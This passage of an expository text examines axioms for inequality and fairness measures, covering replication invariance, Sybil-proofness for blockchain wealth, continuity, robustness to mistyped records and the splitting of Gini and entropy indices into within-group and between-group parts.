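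(1 + d + … + d^(λ−1)) · (x₁ + d^λ·x₂ + d^(2λ)·x₃ + …)

The first factor is the same for both lists, so copying has the same effect as replacing the discount factor d with d^λ. For 20 copies, 0.9²⁰ = 0.12, so the comparison is between 1 + 0.12 × 10 = 2.2 and 2 + 0.12 × 2 = 2.24.

Wei's proof for lists of any length uses the same argument, starting from the lowest rank at which the two lists differ. Every difference at a higher rank is multiplied by an extra factor of at most d^λ. This factor shrinks towards zero as λ grows, so with enough copies the lowest difference outweighs all the others combined. The ranking then agrees with *leximin*, which compares the worst-off people first, then the second worst-off if those are tied, and so on.

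Someone who accepts leximin for other reasons may not mind the reversal. Wei answers that the reversal itself is the problem. Copying doesn't change the pattern of each distribution or how their totals compare, so a change in the number of copies seems a poor reason to rank the distributions differently.

A defender of rank weights can give a better reply by letting the weights depend on the fraction of people who are worse off instead of the number. If a population of n people uses the discount factor 0.81^(1/n), two people get a factor of 0.9 and forty people get 0.995. The twenty people with 10 then count for 0.9 times as much as the twenty with 1, just as in the original pair, and the order never reverses. The Gini coefficient also works this way, since the mean multiplied by one minus the Gini coefficient is a rank-weighted sum. Its weights are ¾ and ¼ for two people. For four people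 they are 7/16, 5/16, 3/16 and 1/16, so the poorer half still gets ¾ of the total weight. The theorem applies only to discounting at a fixed rate per person, although Wei presents it as an impossibility result for the rank-weighted view.

Keeping the fixed rate has an awkward consequence in large populations, even for someone who believes that a person's claim weakens with every additional person who is worse off. At d = 0.9, the hundredth-poorest person counts for about 0.00003 times as much as the poorest. In a country of millions, the poorest hundred people would carry about 99.997 per cent of the total weight.

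A welfare measure can pass the replication test without being sensible. Wei also considers discounting by distinct levels of utility, so that everyone at the lowest level has a weight of 1, everyone at the next level a weight of d, and so on. Copying the population doesn't change the levels or their weights, so it never changes the ranking. But suppose ten people have a utility of 1 and ten have a utility of 10. With d = 0.9, their welfare is 10 + 90 = 100. Twenty people spaced evenly between 9 and 10 are nearly equal and much better off overall, but their welfare is only 82. Because no two of them have exactly the same utility, they occupy twenty levels, and the top one gets a weight of 0.14.

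### False identities

Replication invariance assumes that the analyst knows how many people there are, but on many digital platforms nobody knows this. In 2018 the economist Nouriel Roubini called Bitcoin more unequal than any human society, citing a Gini coefficient of 0.88. But one person can have many Bitcoin addresses, and bitcoin.org advises users to protect their privacy by taking a new address for every payment they receive.

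Yaish and co-authors ask whether any inequality measure could work when people can secretly hold several accounts, which computer scientists call *Sybils*. Splitting a fortune between accounts can raise or lower measured inequality, so the measured value is not even a lower bound on the true one. In the paper's example of a rise, two people have 10 each and one of them moves 1 unit to a second account. This changes (10, 10) to (10, 9, 1) and raises the Gini coefficient from 0 to 0.3. If instead the richer person in (5, 10) opens a second account and divides the money equally, the list becomes (5, 5, 5) and the Gini coefficient falls from 0.167 to 0.

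Yaish and colleagues attribute the rise in the first example to the transfer principle. That principle only compares lists of the same length, so the argument also needs the convention that every equal allocation scores zero. The transfer principle makes (10, 9, 1) more unequal than three equal accounts, and the convention gives those the same score as two equal accounts.

A measure is *Sybil-proof* if splitting holdings among false names never changes it. The central theorem is that no Sybil-proof measure satisfies the transfer principle, and the proof needs only one person with one unit of wealth. That person can split the wealth between two accounts as (0.5, 0.5) or as (0.9, 0.1). A Sybil-proof measure must give both lists the same score as the undivided holding, (1). But a transfer of 0.4 turns (0.9, 0.1) into (0.5, 0.5), so the transfer principle requires (0.9, 0.1) to score as more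 unequal.

Weakening the transfer principle doesn't help much. Suppose we require only that the measure be zero at equality and positive everywhere else. Then (5, 10) must have a positive score and (5, 5, 5) a score of zero, yet the two scores would still have to be equal.

The remaining Sybil-proof measures depend only on total wealth, because any list of accounts could belong to one owner and must therefore get the same score as a single account holding the total. If such a measure is also scale-invariant, it must be constant, since rescaling changes the total but not the score. A continuous measure that is replication-invariant must be constant too. Duplicating every account doubles the total without changing the score, so halving the total doesn't change the score either. Repeated halving brings any total arbitrarily close to zero, so by continuity every total gets the same score as zero.

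The theorem's requirement is strict, because the measure must withstand any amount of splitting without any information about who owns what. A better formula therefore can't replace missing records of ownership. Yaish and colleagues suggest looking for measures that tolerate a limited number of false accounts, or that are approximately right, though they note that the necessary limits are hard to estimate in practice. Researchers have tried to group blockchain addresses by likely owner, but they can seldom check their results against the true owners, and some cryptographic protocols make accounts impossible to link.

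The Herfindahl index, a measure of concentration, has the advantage that splitting a share between accounts always lowers it. Splitting a share into parts a and b replaces (a + b)² with a² + b², which is smaller by 2ab. The value across accounts is therefore a lower bound on the true concentration, provided that no account pools money from several owners. Splitting always raises f_β for β below 1, so an operator who relies on f_β will overestimate fairness.

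The Bitcoin figure gives no such bound. Suppose every owner had 300 coins, with 276 at one address and one coin at each of 24 others. The small addresses would make up 96 per cent of all addresses and hold 8 per cent of the coins, so the Gini coefficient across addresses would be 0.96 − 0.08 = 0.88, even though all owners had equal holdings. Nobody thinks that Bitcoin looks like this, but ruling it out requires evidence other than the figure of 0.88.

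### Who or what counts as one

False names are an extreme case of a common problem, the difficulty of matching wealth to its owners. Rich people hold assets through trusts and shell companies, and a tax auditor may see all the wealth without knowing who owns it. The choice of unit affects allocation as well as measurement. Some blockchain platforms attract users by giving every account the same reward, and people known as airdrop farmers open many accounts to collect it repeatedly. The rewards sometimes carry votes on how the platform is run, so a rule that treats all accounts equally can give control to whoever opened the most.

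Networks have the same weakness. If a router divides a link equally among connections, a program with ten connections gets ten times as much as a program with one. Jain's index is 1 when calculated over the eleven connections but 0.60 when calculated over the two programs.

Even when everyone is honest, measured inequality can depend on whether the unit is the person or the household. Suppose one couple earns 0 and 60, and another earns 30 and 30. The Gini coefficient is 0.375 across the four people and 0 across the two households. Crediting each person with half of their household's income also gives 0, but this assumes that the first couple shares its money equally, which anyone worried about financial dependence within marriages would reject.

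The choice of unit also affects measures of inequality between countries. Suppose two countries with equal populations have average incomes of 1 and 3. If each country counts once, the Gini coefficient of the averages is 0.25. If the poorer country then splits into two identical halves, the averages become (1, 1, 3) and the coefficient rises to 0.267, although nobody's income has changed. Weighting each country by its population keeps the coefficient at 0.25, because each person then counts equally regardless of borders.

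## Continuity

Recorded amounts contain errors. A survey respondent rounds a salary, or a router's counter misses a few packets. A measure is *continuous* if sufficiently small changes in the amounts change the score as little as we like. More exactly, f is continuous at an allocation x if, for every tolerance ε > 0, there is a distance δ > 0 such that f(y) is within ε of f(x) whenever y has the same number of people as x and every yᵢ is within δ of xᵢ. For example, raising the 6 in (1, 2, 3, 6) to 6.01 moves the Gini coefficient from 0.3333 to 0.3337.

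The economist Satya Chakravarty regards continuity as a minimal condition for a fairness measure. Tsang and Shehadeh, who cite him, add that when a measure is continuous, a small change in a planner's decision changes measured fairness only slightly. However, a small change in measured fairness can still accompany a large change in the best decision. In the ventilator example, welfare is continuous in the patients' chances of survival, yet a small rise in the number of weak patients can reverse the best policy.

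Continuity also has a role in proofs. Lan lists it first among the axioms for the f_β family, and it is also an axiom for Rényi entropy. Such proofs can derive the formula for rational shares first, then use continuity to extend it to irrational shares. Under the partition axiom, an analyst can treat shares of ¼ and ¾ as four equal users in groups of one and three, so the scores of equal splits determine the score of (¼, ¾). No finite number of equal users can be grouped to give shares of 1/√2 and 1 − 1/√2. But the rational shares (0.7, 0.3), (0.71, 0.29) and (0.707, 0.293) approach them, and at β = −1 they score 1.724, 1.700 and 1.7074. A continuous measure must give the irrational shares the limit of such scores, about 1.7071.

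Without continuity, the equations in these proofs can have very strange solutions. Suppose a measure adds up h(s) over the users' shares, and h must satisfy h(s·t) = h(s)·h(t) so that the sum splits into a part between groups and a part within them. Powers, h(s) = sʳ, satisfy this equation, but so does a function with h(2) = 4 and h(3) = 27, which squares 2 but cubes 3. This function maps 3¹²/2¹⁹, which is about 1.014, to 27¹²/4¹⁹, or about 546,000. Raising a user's share by about 1.4 per cent would then multiply that user's term in the sum by about 546,000. Continuity leaves only the powers and the function that is always zero, but so would a rule that h must never switch between rising and falling. Used this way, the axiom is a convenience that few people would object to on moral grounds.

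### Jumps at a line

The poverty headcount, the share of people with incomes below the poverty line, is not continuous. If the line is 10 and four people have incomes of 3, 9.99, 15 and 21, the headcount is a half. Giving the second person another 0.01 lowers it to a quarter. If a survey rounds incomes to the nearest unit, anyone with at least 9.5 but less than 10 is not counted as poor.

Sen's index jumps as well, from 0.234 to 0.175, because its weights depend on how many people are poor. The Foster, Greer and Thorbecke measure barely moves from 0.1225, since a shortfall close to zero adds almost nothing to it. The Sen–Shorrocks–Thon index corrects the problem with Sen's index by weighting each shortfall according to the person's rank in the whole population, and it falls by only 0.0003. Cowell and Flachaire (2013) cover this index among other poverty measures in *Statistical Methods for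 Distributional Analysis*.

If users with nothing don't count, f_β at β = 1 is the number of users who get any resource. This number jumps when a user's allocation rises above zero. It is 3 for (1, 1, 1, 0) and 4 for (1, 1, 1, 0.000001). At β = 0.99, f_β is continuous, but the same change still raises it from 3 to 3.88. Continuity guarantees that the rise stays below 0.1 if the fourth user's share is small enough, but the required share may be too small to measure, and here it is less than about 10⁻¹⁰¹.

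### Scores at zero

Some measures that use logarithms or negative powers have no finite value when somebody has nothing. The table shows what happens to (1, 1, 1, t) as t shrinks.

| Measure | t = 0.01 | t = 0.000001 | t = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theil index | 0.269 | 0.288 | 0.288 |
| Atkinson index, ε = 1 | 0.580 | 0.958 | 1 |
| Mean log deviation | 0.867 | 3.17 | ∞ |
| f_β, β = 2 | −17.6 | −1,732 | −∞ |
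| Users with any resource | 4 | 4 | 3 |

The Theil index and the Atkinson index are continuous at t = 0 (for the Theil index, with the usual convention that 0·ln 0 is 0). The mean log deviation and f_β at β = 2 are continuous only when everyone has a positive amount. Yet Lan defines fairness measures for all non-negative allocations, including those with zeros, and the f_β family includes every β above 1. A literal reading of the continuity axiom would exclude the measures with β above 1.

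Economists often avoid the problem by excluding zero incomes. For example, *On the Influence Function for the Theil-Like Class of Inequality Measures* (Kpanzou, Ba and colleagues, 2018) assumes that nobody has an income of zero. Engineers can't exclude zeros so easily, because "the minimum a user can get is no resource at all" (Jain, Chiu and Hawe, 1984, *A Quantitative Measure Of Fairness And Discrimination For Resource Allocation*).

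Changing the scale works better. For β above 1, −1/f_β ranks allocations with positive shares in the same order as f_β, and it falls continuously to 0 as any user's share falls to zero. At β = 2 it is 0.25 for an equal split among four users and 0.204 for (1, 2, 3, 6). The problem at zero therefore comes from the choice of scale for these measures. Changing the scale doesn't help with the number of users served, because the ranking itself changes abruptly when the count drops from 4 to 3.

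The domain of a continuous, scale-invariant measure must exclude the allocation in which nobody has anything. Scale invariance gives (1, 0), (0.1, 0), (0.01, 0) and so on the same score, so continuity would require (0, 0) to have that score too. By the same argument, (0, 0) would need the score shared by (1, 1), (0.1, 0.1) and so on. The measure would therefore give (1, 0) and (1, 1) the same score.

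### Absolute priority for the worst-off

Leximin, the rule that compares the worst-off first, is not continuous. It ranks (1 + 1/k, 1 + 1/k) above (1, 100) for every positive whole number k, because the worst-off person has more in the first allocation. As k grows, that allocation approaches (1, 1). But leximin ranks (1, 100) above (1, 1), because the worst-off person has 1 in both and the other person has more in (1, 100). A continuous ranking can't reverse like this at the limit.

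If amounts can be any positive real number, no score can represent leximin, not even a discontinuous one. For every amount a, the score of (a, a + 1) would have to be higher than the score of (a, a), which leaves a gap between the two scores. If b is larger than a, leximin ranks (b, b) above (a, a + 1), so the gaps for different amounts never overlap. Each gap would therefore contain a different fraction, which is impossible because there are more positive real numbers than fractions.

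A defender of leximin can reply that money comes in whole pennies. For two people with at most a million pennies each, 1,000,001 times the smaller amount plus the larger one gives exactly the leximin ranking. This answers the mathematical objection, but leximin still ranks £1.01 each above £1 and £100, giving the worst-off person a penny at the expense of £98.99 for the other. People who object to leximin are probably objecting to that trade-off, which does not involve limits.

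The α-fair utility can approximate leximin arbitrarily closely while remaining continuous for positive amounts. An equal split is better than (1, 100) if each person gets more than 1.98 at α = 2, more than 1.08 at α = 10 and more than 1.007 at α = 100.

The simpler rule of looking only at the smallest amount is continuous, but it rates (1, 1) and (1, 100) as equally good. Tsang and Shehadeh present leximin as a remedy for this neglect of everyone else. A continuous rule can give the worst-off absolute priority only if it ignores the other person in such cases. If (1 + 1/k, 1 + 1/k) is at least as good as (1, 100) for every k, then by continuity (1, 1) is too, so the 99 extra units do not improve the allocation.

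### Strict thresholds

Continuity also conflicts with moral views that contain a strict threshold. Wei argues against such views with a version of the trolley problem, in which helping five people puts a sixth at risk. Suppose we may intervene only if the sixth person's risk of death stays below 20 per cent. Under this rule, we may raise the five people's chance of survival from 10 to 20 per cent while raising the sixth person's risk from 0 to 19 per cent, which would save 0.5 lives on average and lose 0.19. But we may not raise the five people's chance from 1 to 99 per cent if the sixth person's risk would go from 19.9 to 20.01 per cent, even though this would save 4.9 lives on average and lose about 0.001.

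Part of the absurdity comes from limiting total risk. A limit on *added* risk would allow the second intervention, though it would still treat an added risk of 19.99 per cent very differently from one of 20.01. Any rule that sorts acts into permitted and forbidden needs a cutoff somewhere. With a continuous score, acts just on either side of the cutoff are almost equally good, so a mistake about which side an act is on does little harm. Someone who believes in a strict threshold thinks such a mistake can be grave.

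The usual description of continuity as a technical axiom is only partly right. People who disagree about *how much* priority the worst-off should get can all accept the axiom, but someone who thinks the priority is absolute, or that a right gives way only beyond a fixed point, has a moral reason to reject it.

Other thresholds are matters of fact, like the 0.6 units of food that each person needs to survive in the earlier example. A measure can be continuous in people's chances of survival and still jump when the amount of food crosses that threshold, so an analyst can often keep the axiom by changing what the amounts represent, in this case from food to chances of survival.

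### One corrupted record

Continuity limits the effect of small errors on a score, but many errors in real data are large, such as a misplaced decimal point or an annual income entered in a column of monthly incomes. Cowell and Victoria-Feser (1996), in *Robustness Properties of Inequality Measures*, showed that contaminated data can severely distort measured inequality and measured changes in it, and that the distortion depends on the measure.

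Suppose a survey covers 1,000 people, with 250 at each of the incomes 1, 2, 3 and 6. In one version of the data, a clerk has mistyped a single 6 as 6,000, and in another, a single 1 as 0.000001.

| Measure | Correct data | One 6 becomes 6,000 | One 1 becomes 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient | 0.333 | 0.777 | 0.334 |
| Theil index | 0.187 | 4.03 | 0.188 |
| GE(2) | 0.194 | 222 | 0.195 |
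| Mean log deviation | 0.203 | 1.29 | 0.216 |
| GE(−1) | 0.25 | 1.75 | 1,500 |
| 90th percentile / 10th percentile | 6 | 6 | 6 |

All six measures are continuous at the correct data, yet one mistyped record in a thousand can make any of them except the percentile ratio useless. Such an error distorts the results far more than ordinary sampling variation does. When Cowell and Flachaire drew two samples of 1,000 from a single distribution resembling German household incomes, the Gini coefficients were 0.303 and 0.285.

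Statisticians study this with the *influence function*. Suppose a fraction ε of the records are false and all show the income z, while the rest come from the true distribution F. The influence function is the rate at which a measure T changes as the first false records appear:

IF(z) = lim_{ε→0} [T((1 − ε)F + ε·δ_z) − T(F)] / ε

where δ_z is a distribution with everyone at z. A measure is robust in this sense if its influence function stays within fixed bounds for every possible z. For the mean log deviation, Kpanzou and colleagues give

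IF(z) = (z − μ)/μ − (ln z − ν)

where ν is the mean of the logarithms. The first term grows without bound as z rises, and the second does so as z approaches zero. For very high incomes, the influence on the Gini coefficient also grows in proportion to z, while the influence on the Theil index grows like z·ln z and the influence on GE(2) like z². Near zero these three stay bounded, but the influence on GE(−1) grows like 1/z, which explains the 1,500 in the table.

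A measure with an unbounded influence function can still have a maximum value. The Gini coefficient can't exceed 1, and GE(2) can't exceed 499.5 for 1,000 people. Cowell and Victoria-Feser (2000) explain in *Distributional Analysis* that a tiny amount of contamination can still change such measures drastically. The mean log deviation has no maximum even for a fixed number of people, so a single false income can make it arbitrarily large.

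Lorenz curves are no less sensitive to a single wrong income. The typing error of 6,000 cuts the poorest half's share of income from 25 per cent to 8.3 per cent, although nobody in that half has a wrong record. Cowell and Victoria-Feser prove that every point on the Lorenz curve between its two ends has an unbounded influence function, because calculating a share means dividing by the mean, which one extreme income can change by any amount.

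Percentile ratios usually have bounded influence, and *A Simple and Effective Inequality Measure* (2016) proposes an index that averages ratios of this kind. But a few false incomes can change a percentile sharply if it falls next to a gap in the distribution. If half the population has incomes between 1 and 2 and the other half between 5 and 6, a few false high incomes can move the median from 2 to 5. Percentile ratios also violate the transfer principle, which is related to their bounded influence. A ratio that is unaffected by a false income of 6,000 at the top would also be unaffected by a true one, and by any transfer among people above the 90th percentile.

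An extreme income can be recorded correctly and still be hard to interpret. In an example from Cowell and Victoria-Feser, one population has incomes of (50, 100, …, 100, 150) and another has (49, 100, …, 100, 151), so the first Lorenz-dominates the second. Then everyone in the first population pays 1 for a lottery ticket, and the richest person wins. With 1,000 people, the incomes become 49, 99 for nearly everyone and 1,149 for the winner, so the second population now dominates. An analyst should count the jackpot if they care about what people end up with, but not if they care about people's prospects before the draw. This is the same choice as in the coin toss for food.

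One remedy for bad data is to trim the tails. If we drop the ten highest and ten lowest incomes from the survey with the false 6,000, the Gini coefficient is 0.331, almost the correct figure. But trimming gives the same result if the 6,000 is genuine, in which case one person has two-thirds of all the income and the correct figure is 0.777. Another remedy is to fit a model to the upper tail. Cowell and Flachaire (2007) found in *Income distribution and inequality measurement* that this can greatly improve even the measures most sensitive to extreme values.

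## Splitting total inequality into parts within and between groups

Relative global inequality has fallen since 1975 because gaps between countries have narrowed, even though gaps within countries have widened. To compare the two changes, economists need a measure that splits into a part within countries and a part between them. They also split inequality this way by region, sex, age and education.

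A measure is *additively decomposable* if, however we sort the population into groups,

I(x) = Σ w_g · I(x_g) + I(smoothed x)

where x_g lists the amounts in group g and the weight w_g depends only on the groups' sizes and means. In the smoothed list, everyone has the mean of their own group. The sum is the within-group part, and the last term is the between-group part.

Suppose the people with 1 and 2 form one group and those with 3 and 6 form another, written (1, 2 | 3, 6). Replacing each amount with its group's mean gives the smoothed list (1.5, 1.5, 4.5, 4.5). In each group one person has twice as much as the other, so a relative measure gives both groups the same inequality.

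| Measure | Inequality in each group | Weights | Within | Between | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theil index | 0.057 | 0.25 and 0.75 | 0.057 | 0.131 | 0.187 |
| Mean log deviation | 0.059 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.059 | 0.144 | 0.203 |
| GE(2) | 0.056 | 0.125 and 1.125 | 0.069 | 0.125 | 0.194 |

The Theil index weights groups by their share of income, and the mean log deviation weights them by their share of people. The weights for GE(2) add up to 1.25 rather than 1, so its within-group part is not an average of the groups' inequalities. That part is 0.069, even though neither group has an inequality above 0.056.

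All these weights follow one rule. Let p be a group's share of the population and q its share of the total. GE(α) averages (xᵢ/μ)^α over people, and for a member of the group xᵢ/μ is (xᵢ/μ_g)·(q/p), where μ_g is the group's mean. The group's inequality therefore enters the total with the weight

w = p · (q/p)^α = p^(1−α) · q^α

The group weights add up to Σ w_g = 1 + α(α − 1)·B, where B is the between-group part. This sum is one for every grouping only when α is 0 or 1, because α(α − 1) is then zero. In the example, the weights add up to 1 + 2 × 0.125 = 1.25 for GE(2) and to 0.966 for α = ½.

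### The theorems of Bourguignon and Shorrocks

Bourguignon (1979), in *Decomposable Income Inequality Measures*, required the within-group part to be a weighted average of the inequality within each group. Suppose a measure meets this requirement, is differentiable, anonymous, scale-invariant and zero at equality, and satisfies the strict transfer principle. It must then be a constant multiple of the mean log deviation if the weights are population shares, or of the Theil index if they are income shares.

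In *The Class of Additively Decomposable Inequality Measures*, Shorrocks (1980) allowed the weights to be any function of the groups' sizes and means. He also imposed the mild restrictions that the measure be smooth, anonymous, zero at equality and positive everywhere else. Adding scale invariance and replication invariance leaves only the generalised entropy class. He had already found the same kind of one-parameter family within a wide class of indices in *On a Class of Additively Decomposable Inequality Measures* (Shorrocks, 1977).

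The proof has two main steps, and the first is where the substantive assumption does its work. Take four people and sort them into two pairs. As long as each pair keeps its total, the smoothed list and the weights stay fixed. A transfer inside one pair must then change total inequality by the same amount no matter how the other pair divides its money. Since we could have paired the people in any other way, this holds for every pair. A smooth measure can behave like this only if it adds up some function φ of each person's amount, apart from a factor that depends on the mean:

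I(x) = [(1/n) Σ φ(xᵢ) − φ(μ)] / θ(μ)

Subtracting φ(μ) makes the measure zero at equality. The measure is positive everywhere else only if φ is strictly convex, so the transfer principle follows and Shorrocks does not need to assume it.

Scale invariance then determines φ. Multiplying every amount by c can only multiply the numerator by a constant, so the second derivative of φ must satisfy φ″(cx) = k(c)·φ″(x) for some function k. As with the similar equation in the discussion of continuity, only powers solve this, so φ″(x) is a constant multiple of x^(α−2). Integrating twice gives x^α / (α(α − 1)), except that α = 1 gives x·ln x and α = 0 gives −ln x. Integration also adds a linear term, but it cancels because the average of the xᵢ is μ. With θ(μ) = μ^α, the formula is GE(α).

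A reader who wants to reject the class can dispute the first step, which requires the effect of closing a gap between two people to be independent of how the others share their money. That independence fails if the gap matters more, or less, because of what others have. Temkin's complaints about the best-off person depend on others in this way.

Jain's index and the Atkinson index are not additively decomposable, but each is a transformation of a measure that is. *Inequality Decomposition by Population Subgroups* (Shorrocks, 1984) studies a weaker condition that allows such transformations. Network engineers multiply the within-group and between-group parts instead of adding them.

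### Removing the gap first or last

There is more than one way to measure how much of the inequality in (1, 2 | 3, 6) is due to the gap between the groups. One is to replace each value with its group's mean and measure the inequality that remains. Another is to scale both groups to the same mean, which gives (2, 4 | 2, 4), and measure how much inequality falls. Both methods give 0.144 with the mean log deviation, but with GE(2) the first gives 0.125 and the second gives 0.139.

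*Path independent inequality measures* (Foster and Shneyerov, 2000) calls a measure *path independent* if the two methods always agree. For such a measure, the within-group part is the inequality of the list after the groups are scaled to have equal means.

The Theil index passes the test on (1, 2 | 3, 6), but only because the two groups are equally unequal. With (1, 3 | 4, 4), smoothing incomes within each group leaves 0.057 of a total of 0.100, so more than half of the inequality appears to lie between the groups. Scaling the groups to equal means, (1.5, 4.5 | 3, 3), removes only 0.035, or about a third. The results differ because equalizing the means raises the poorer group's weight from a third to a half, and all the inequality within groups is in that group. As group means converge, the Theil index can therefore show rising inequality within groups even though everyone's income relative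 to their group's mean is unchanged.

Path independence leaves a single family of relative measures. If M_q is the generalised mean of order q, the qth root of the average of the xᵢ^q, and M₀ is the geometric mean, the family is

I_q(x) = (1/q) · ln(M_q / M₀)

and each measure uses M_q to represent a group's income. At q = 1 this is the ordinary mean, and the measure is the mean log deviation. As q tends to zero, the formula tends to half the variance of logarithms, which splits neatly by group but violates the transfer principle. A clean split is therefore no guarantee that a measure is sensible in other respects.

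An earlier paper, *A general class of additively decomposable inequality measures* (Foster and Shneyerov, 1999), describes a two-parameter class of measures that includes both this family and the generalised entropy class. One of the parameters sets the type of mean. The paper's proof doesn't assume continuity.

Someone who wants ordinary group means and an unambiguous split is left with only the mean log deviation. Its main drawback is that a single zero income makes it infinite.

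### The Gini coefficient and overlap

The Gini coefficient, which is far more widely used, fails at the first step of Shorrocks's proof. Suppose one pair has 3 and 5 and the other has 2 and 6. If the person with 5 gives one unit to the person with 3, the coefficient falls from 0.219 to 0.188. If the other pair had 4 each instead, the group sizes and means would be the same, but the same transfer would lower the coefficient three times as much, from 0.094 to zero.

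Economists have split the Gini coefficient into parts since Bhattacharya and Mahalanobis did so in 1967. The between-group part is the Gini coefficient after each person's value is replaced by their group's mean. The within-group part is Σ p_g·q_g·G_g, where p_g is group g's share of the population, q_g is its share of the total amount, and G_g is the coefficient inside the group. For (1, 2 | 3, 6), the parts are 0.250 and 0.083, which add up to the total of 0.333. The parts add up to the total whenever the groups' ranges don't overlap. If we group the same people as (1, 6 | 2, 3), the between-group part is 0.083 and the within-group part is 0.125, so 0.125 of the total is in neither part.

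The remainder can be found by counting gaps. The six gaps between pairs of people add up to 16, and those within the two groups account for 5 + 1 = 6. Between the groups, the person with 6 is ahead of the people with 2 and 3 by a total of 7, as we would expect from the group with the higher mean. The person with 1 is in the same group but is behind them by a total of 3. The gaps in the smoothed list add up to only the net amount, 7 − 3 = 4. The remaining 6 is the *overlap* term, which is twice the total of the gaps where the person from the group with the higher mean has less.

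Graham Pyatt interpreted the three terms in 1976 through a game in which each person draws another at random and may take that person's income instead of their own. The average gain, divided by the mean income, is the Gini coefficient. Lambert and Aronson showed in 1993 that the overlap term is also twice an area on the Lorenz graph. If we plot the cumulative shares with everyone in the poorer group first, in the order 2, 3, 1, 6, the resulting curve is above the Lorenz curve, and twice the area between them is 0.125.

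*The Gini Coefficient Reveals More* (Lambert and Decoster, 2005) quotes a complaint from Mookherjee and Shorrocks that the overlap term is an "awkward interaction effect". Branko Milanovic was more comfortable with it, since a large overlap between regions means that a person's income depends less on where they live. The term is too large to ignore. In Milanovic's figures for 1993, it was 6.8 of the 57.8 Gini points for the world, and 30.3 of the 55.6 for Latin America and the Caribbean.

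Lambert and Decoster prove that scaling up the incomes of the poorer group raises the overlap term until it peaks when the two group means are equal. They also prove that an equalising transfer within a group can lower the term but never raise it. If the person with 6 in (1, 6 | 2, 3) gives one unit to the person with 1, the sum of gaps falls from 16 to 10. The within-group part falls by 2 and the overlap term by 4, so an analyst who looks only at the within-group part would miss two-thirds of the transfer's effect.

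The usual within-group part of the Gini coefficient weights each group's inequality by p·q, its population share times its income share. In *Within-group inequality* (2024), Fleurbaey, Lambert and colleagues changed one group's mean in simulated data while holding its relative inequality fixed, and the within-group part changed as well. Scaling the groups to a common mean gives weights of p² instead and removes this effect, but the corresponding between-group part then responds to inequality inside the groups. The researchers suggest combining the usual between-group part with the p² version of the within-group part, and accepting a residual that can remain even when the groups' incomes don't overlap.

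### Making the parts add up

Several methods split the Gini coefficient without a residual. Camilo Dagum, who thought comparing groups by their means alone was an oversimplification, counted every gap between members of different groups as between-group inequality.

*Shapley-value attribution*, named after a game-theory rule for dividing a joint payoff among players, averages the effect of removing a component over every order of removal. For (1, 2 | 3, 6), scaling the groups to equal means lowers the Gini coefficient by 0.167 if done first and by 0.250 if done after smoothing, so the between-group part is the average, 0.208. The method works with any measure, and the parts always sum to total inequality. But each part is an average of two different effects and need not equal the inequality of any actual or smoothed distribution.

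Heikkuri and Schief (2026), in *Subgroup Decomposition of the Gini Coefficient*, start from axioms for the two parts instead and prove that only one split satisfies them. The within-group part is

G_W = (Σ √(p_g · q_g · G_g))²

and the between-group part is the rest. For (1, 2 | 3, 6) these are 0.156 and 0.178. If all groups have identical distributions, the p_g and q_g are equal, so G_W is the whole Gini coefficient and the between-group part is zero, as one would want. The usual formula without the square roots fails this test and puts the difference into the overlap term. The same axiomatic framework also yields the standard splits for generalised entropy measures, which is some evidence that the authors did not tailor it to the Gini coefficient. Heikkuri, Schief and Välimäki (2025) provide the calculation in *GINIDECOMP*, a command for the statistics program Stata.

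The table shows the between-group share of total inequality by each method, for two ways of sorting the same four people.

| Method | Groups {1, 2} and {3, 6} | Groups {1, 6} and {2, 3} |
|---|---|---|
| Mean log deviation | 71% | 7% |
| Gini, group means | 75% | 25% |
| Gini, all gaps across groups (Dagum) | 75% | 63% |
| Gini, Shapley value | 63% | 19% |
| Gini, Heikkuri and Schief | 53% | 35% |

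For the second grouping, the between-group share ranges from 7 to 63 per cent. Much of this range comes from how each method defines a difference between groups. The mean log deviation compares only the means, which are fairly close at 3.5 and 2.5. Dagum's method and that of Heikkuri and Schief also respond to one group being spread out and the other not. With (1, 5 | 3), where both groups have a mean of 3, the new split still puts half of the Gini coefficient between the groups. That is reasonable if the question is whether the groups have different distributions, but it would mislead someone asking whether one group is richer on average.

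### When the between-group part is negative

An analyst might calculate the within-group part of a measure using the wrong weights for that measure, subtract it from the total and call the rest "between groups". Komarova (2026), in *Understanding Classical Decomposability of Inequality Measures*, works out what can go wrong with two people in one group and one in the other. This is the smallest case that matters, because splitting two people into separate groups leaves no inequality within either group. Only shares count, so every such distribution is a point in a triangle, and one can map where the implied parts behave properly. The implied between-group part should depend only on the groups' means, never be negative, be zero exactly when the means are equal, and rise as they move apart.

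In one of Komarova's examples, one group is a pair of people with $0 and $46,500, and the other is a single person with $43,500, almost twice the pair's average of $23,250. The Theil index is 0.406 for all three people and 0.693 for the pair. Weighting the pair's index by its population share of two-thirds gives a within-group part of 0.462, so the implied between-group part is −0.056. Taken literally, this negative value means that the gap between the groups reduces total inequality.

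Using the Theil index's own weights, which are income shares, corrects the error. The pair has 51.7 per cent of the income, which gives a within-group part of 0.358 and a between-group part of 0.048. The wrong weight is 0.15 too high, and multiplying this excess by the pair's own index of 0.693 gives the whole error in the between-group part. This example is extreme because one person has nothing, but the wrong weight can also make the implied between-group part negative for ordinary incomes. As the group means approach each other, the true between-group part shrinks in proportion to the square of the gap, while the weighting error shrinks only in proportion to the gap. With incomes of $10,000 and $20,000 in the pair and $16,000 for the third person, the implied between-group part is slightly negative, at −0.0004.

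The mean log deviation can fail in the same way if an analyst weights it by income shares. Using the right weights prevents this for both measures. The coefficient of variation isn't additively decomposable, so no weights make its split exact. In Komarova's example, it comes out at −0.075 with population weights. Squaring it fixes the problem because half the square is GE(2), which is additively decomposable.

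In Komarova's analysis, the Gini coefficient never gives a negative result, but with population weights its implied between-group part can be too low or too high. For shares of (0, ½ | ½), it is zero, although the third person has twice the pair's average. For (0.433, 0.233 | 0.333), it is 0.033, although the means are equal. Across the measures she examines, the implied within-group part is never negative and always rises as the pair's incomes move apart. Most of the problems are in the between-group part, which is usually the figure people quote.

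The three-person example is relevant to real surveys because all the measures here, except Komarova's version of the coefficient of variation, which divides by n − 1, are replication invariant. Their figures would be the same for a million copies of the three people, sorted into the same two groups. Komarova leaves the question of how often real populations fall into the bad regions of the triangle to future work.

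### What a between-group share shows

The between-group share of inequality describes how incomes are associated with a classification. It does not estimate the classification's causal effect on incomes, even when the measure splits exactly into within-group and between-group parts.

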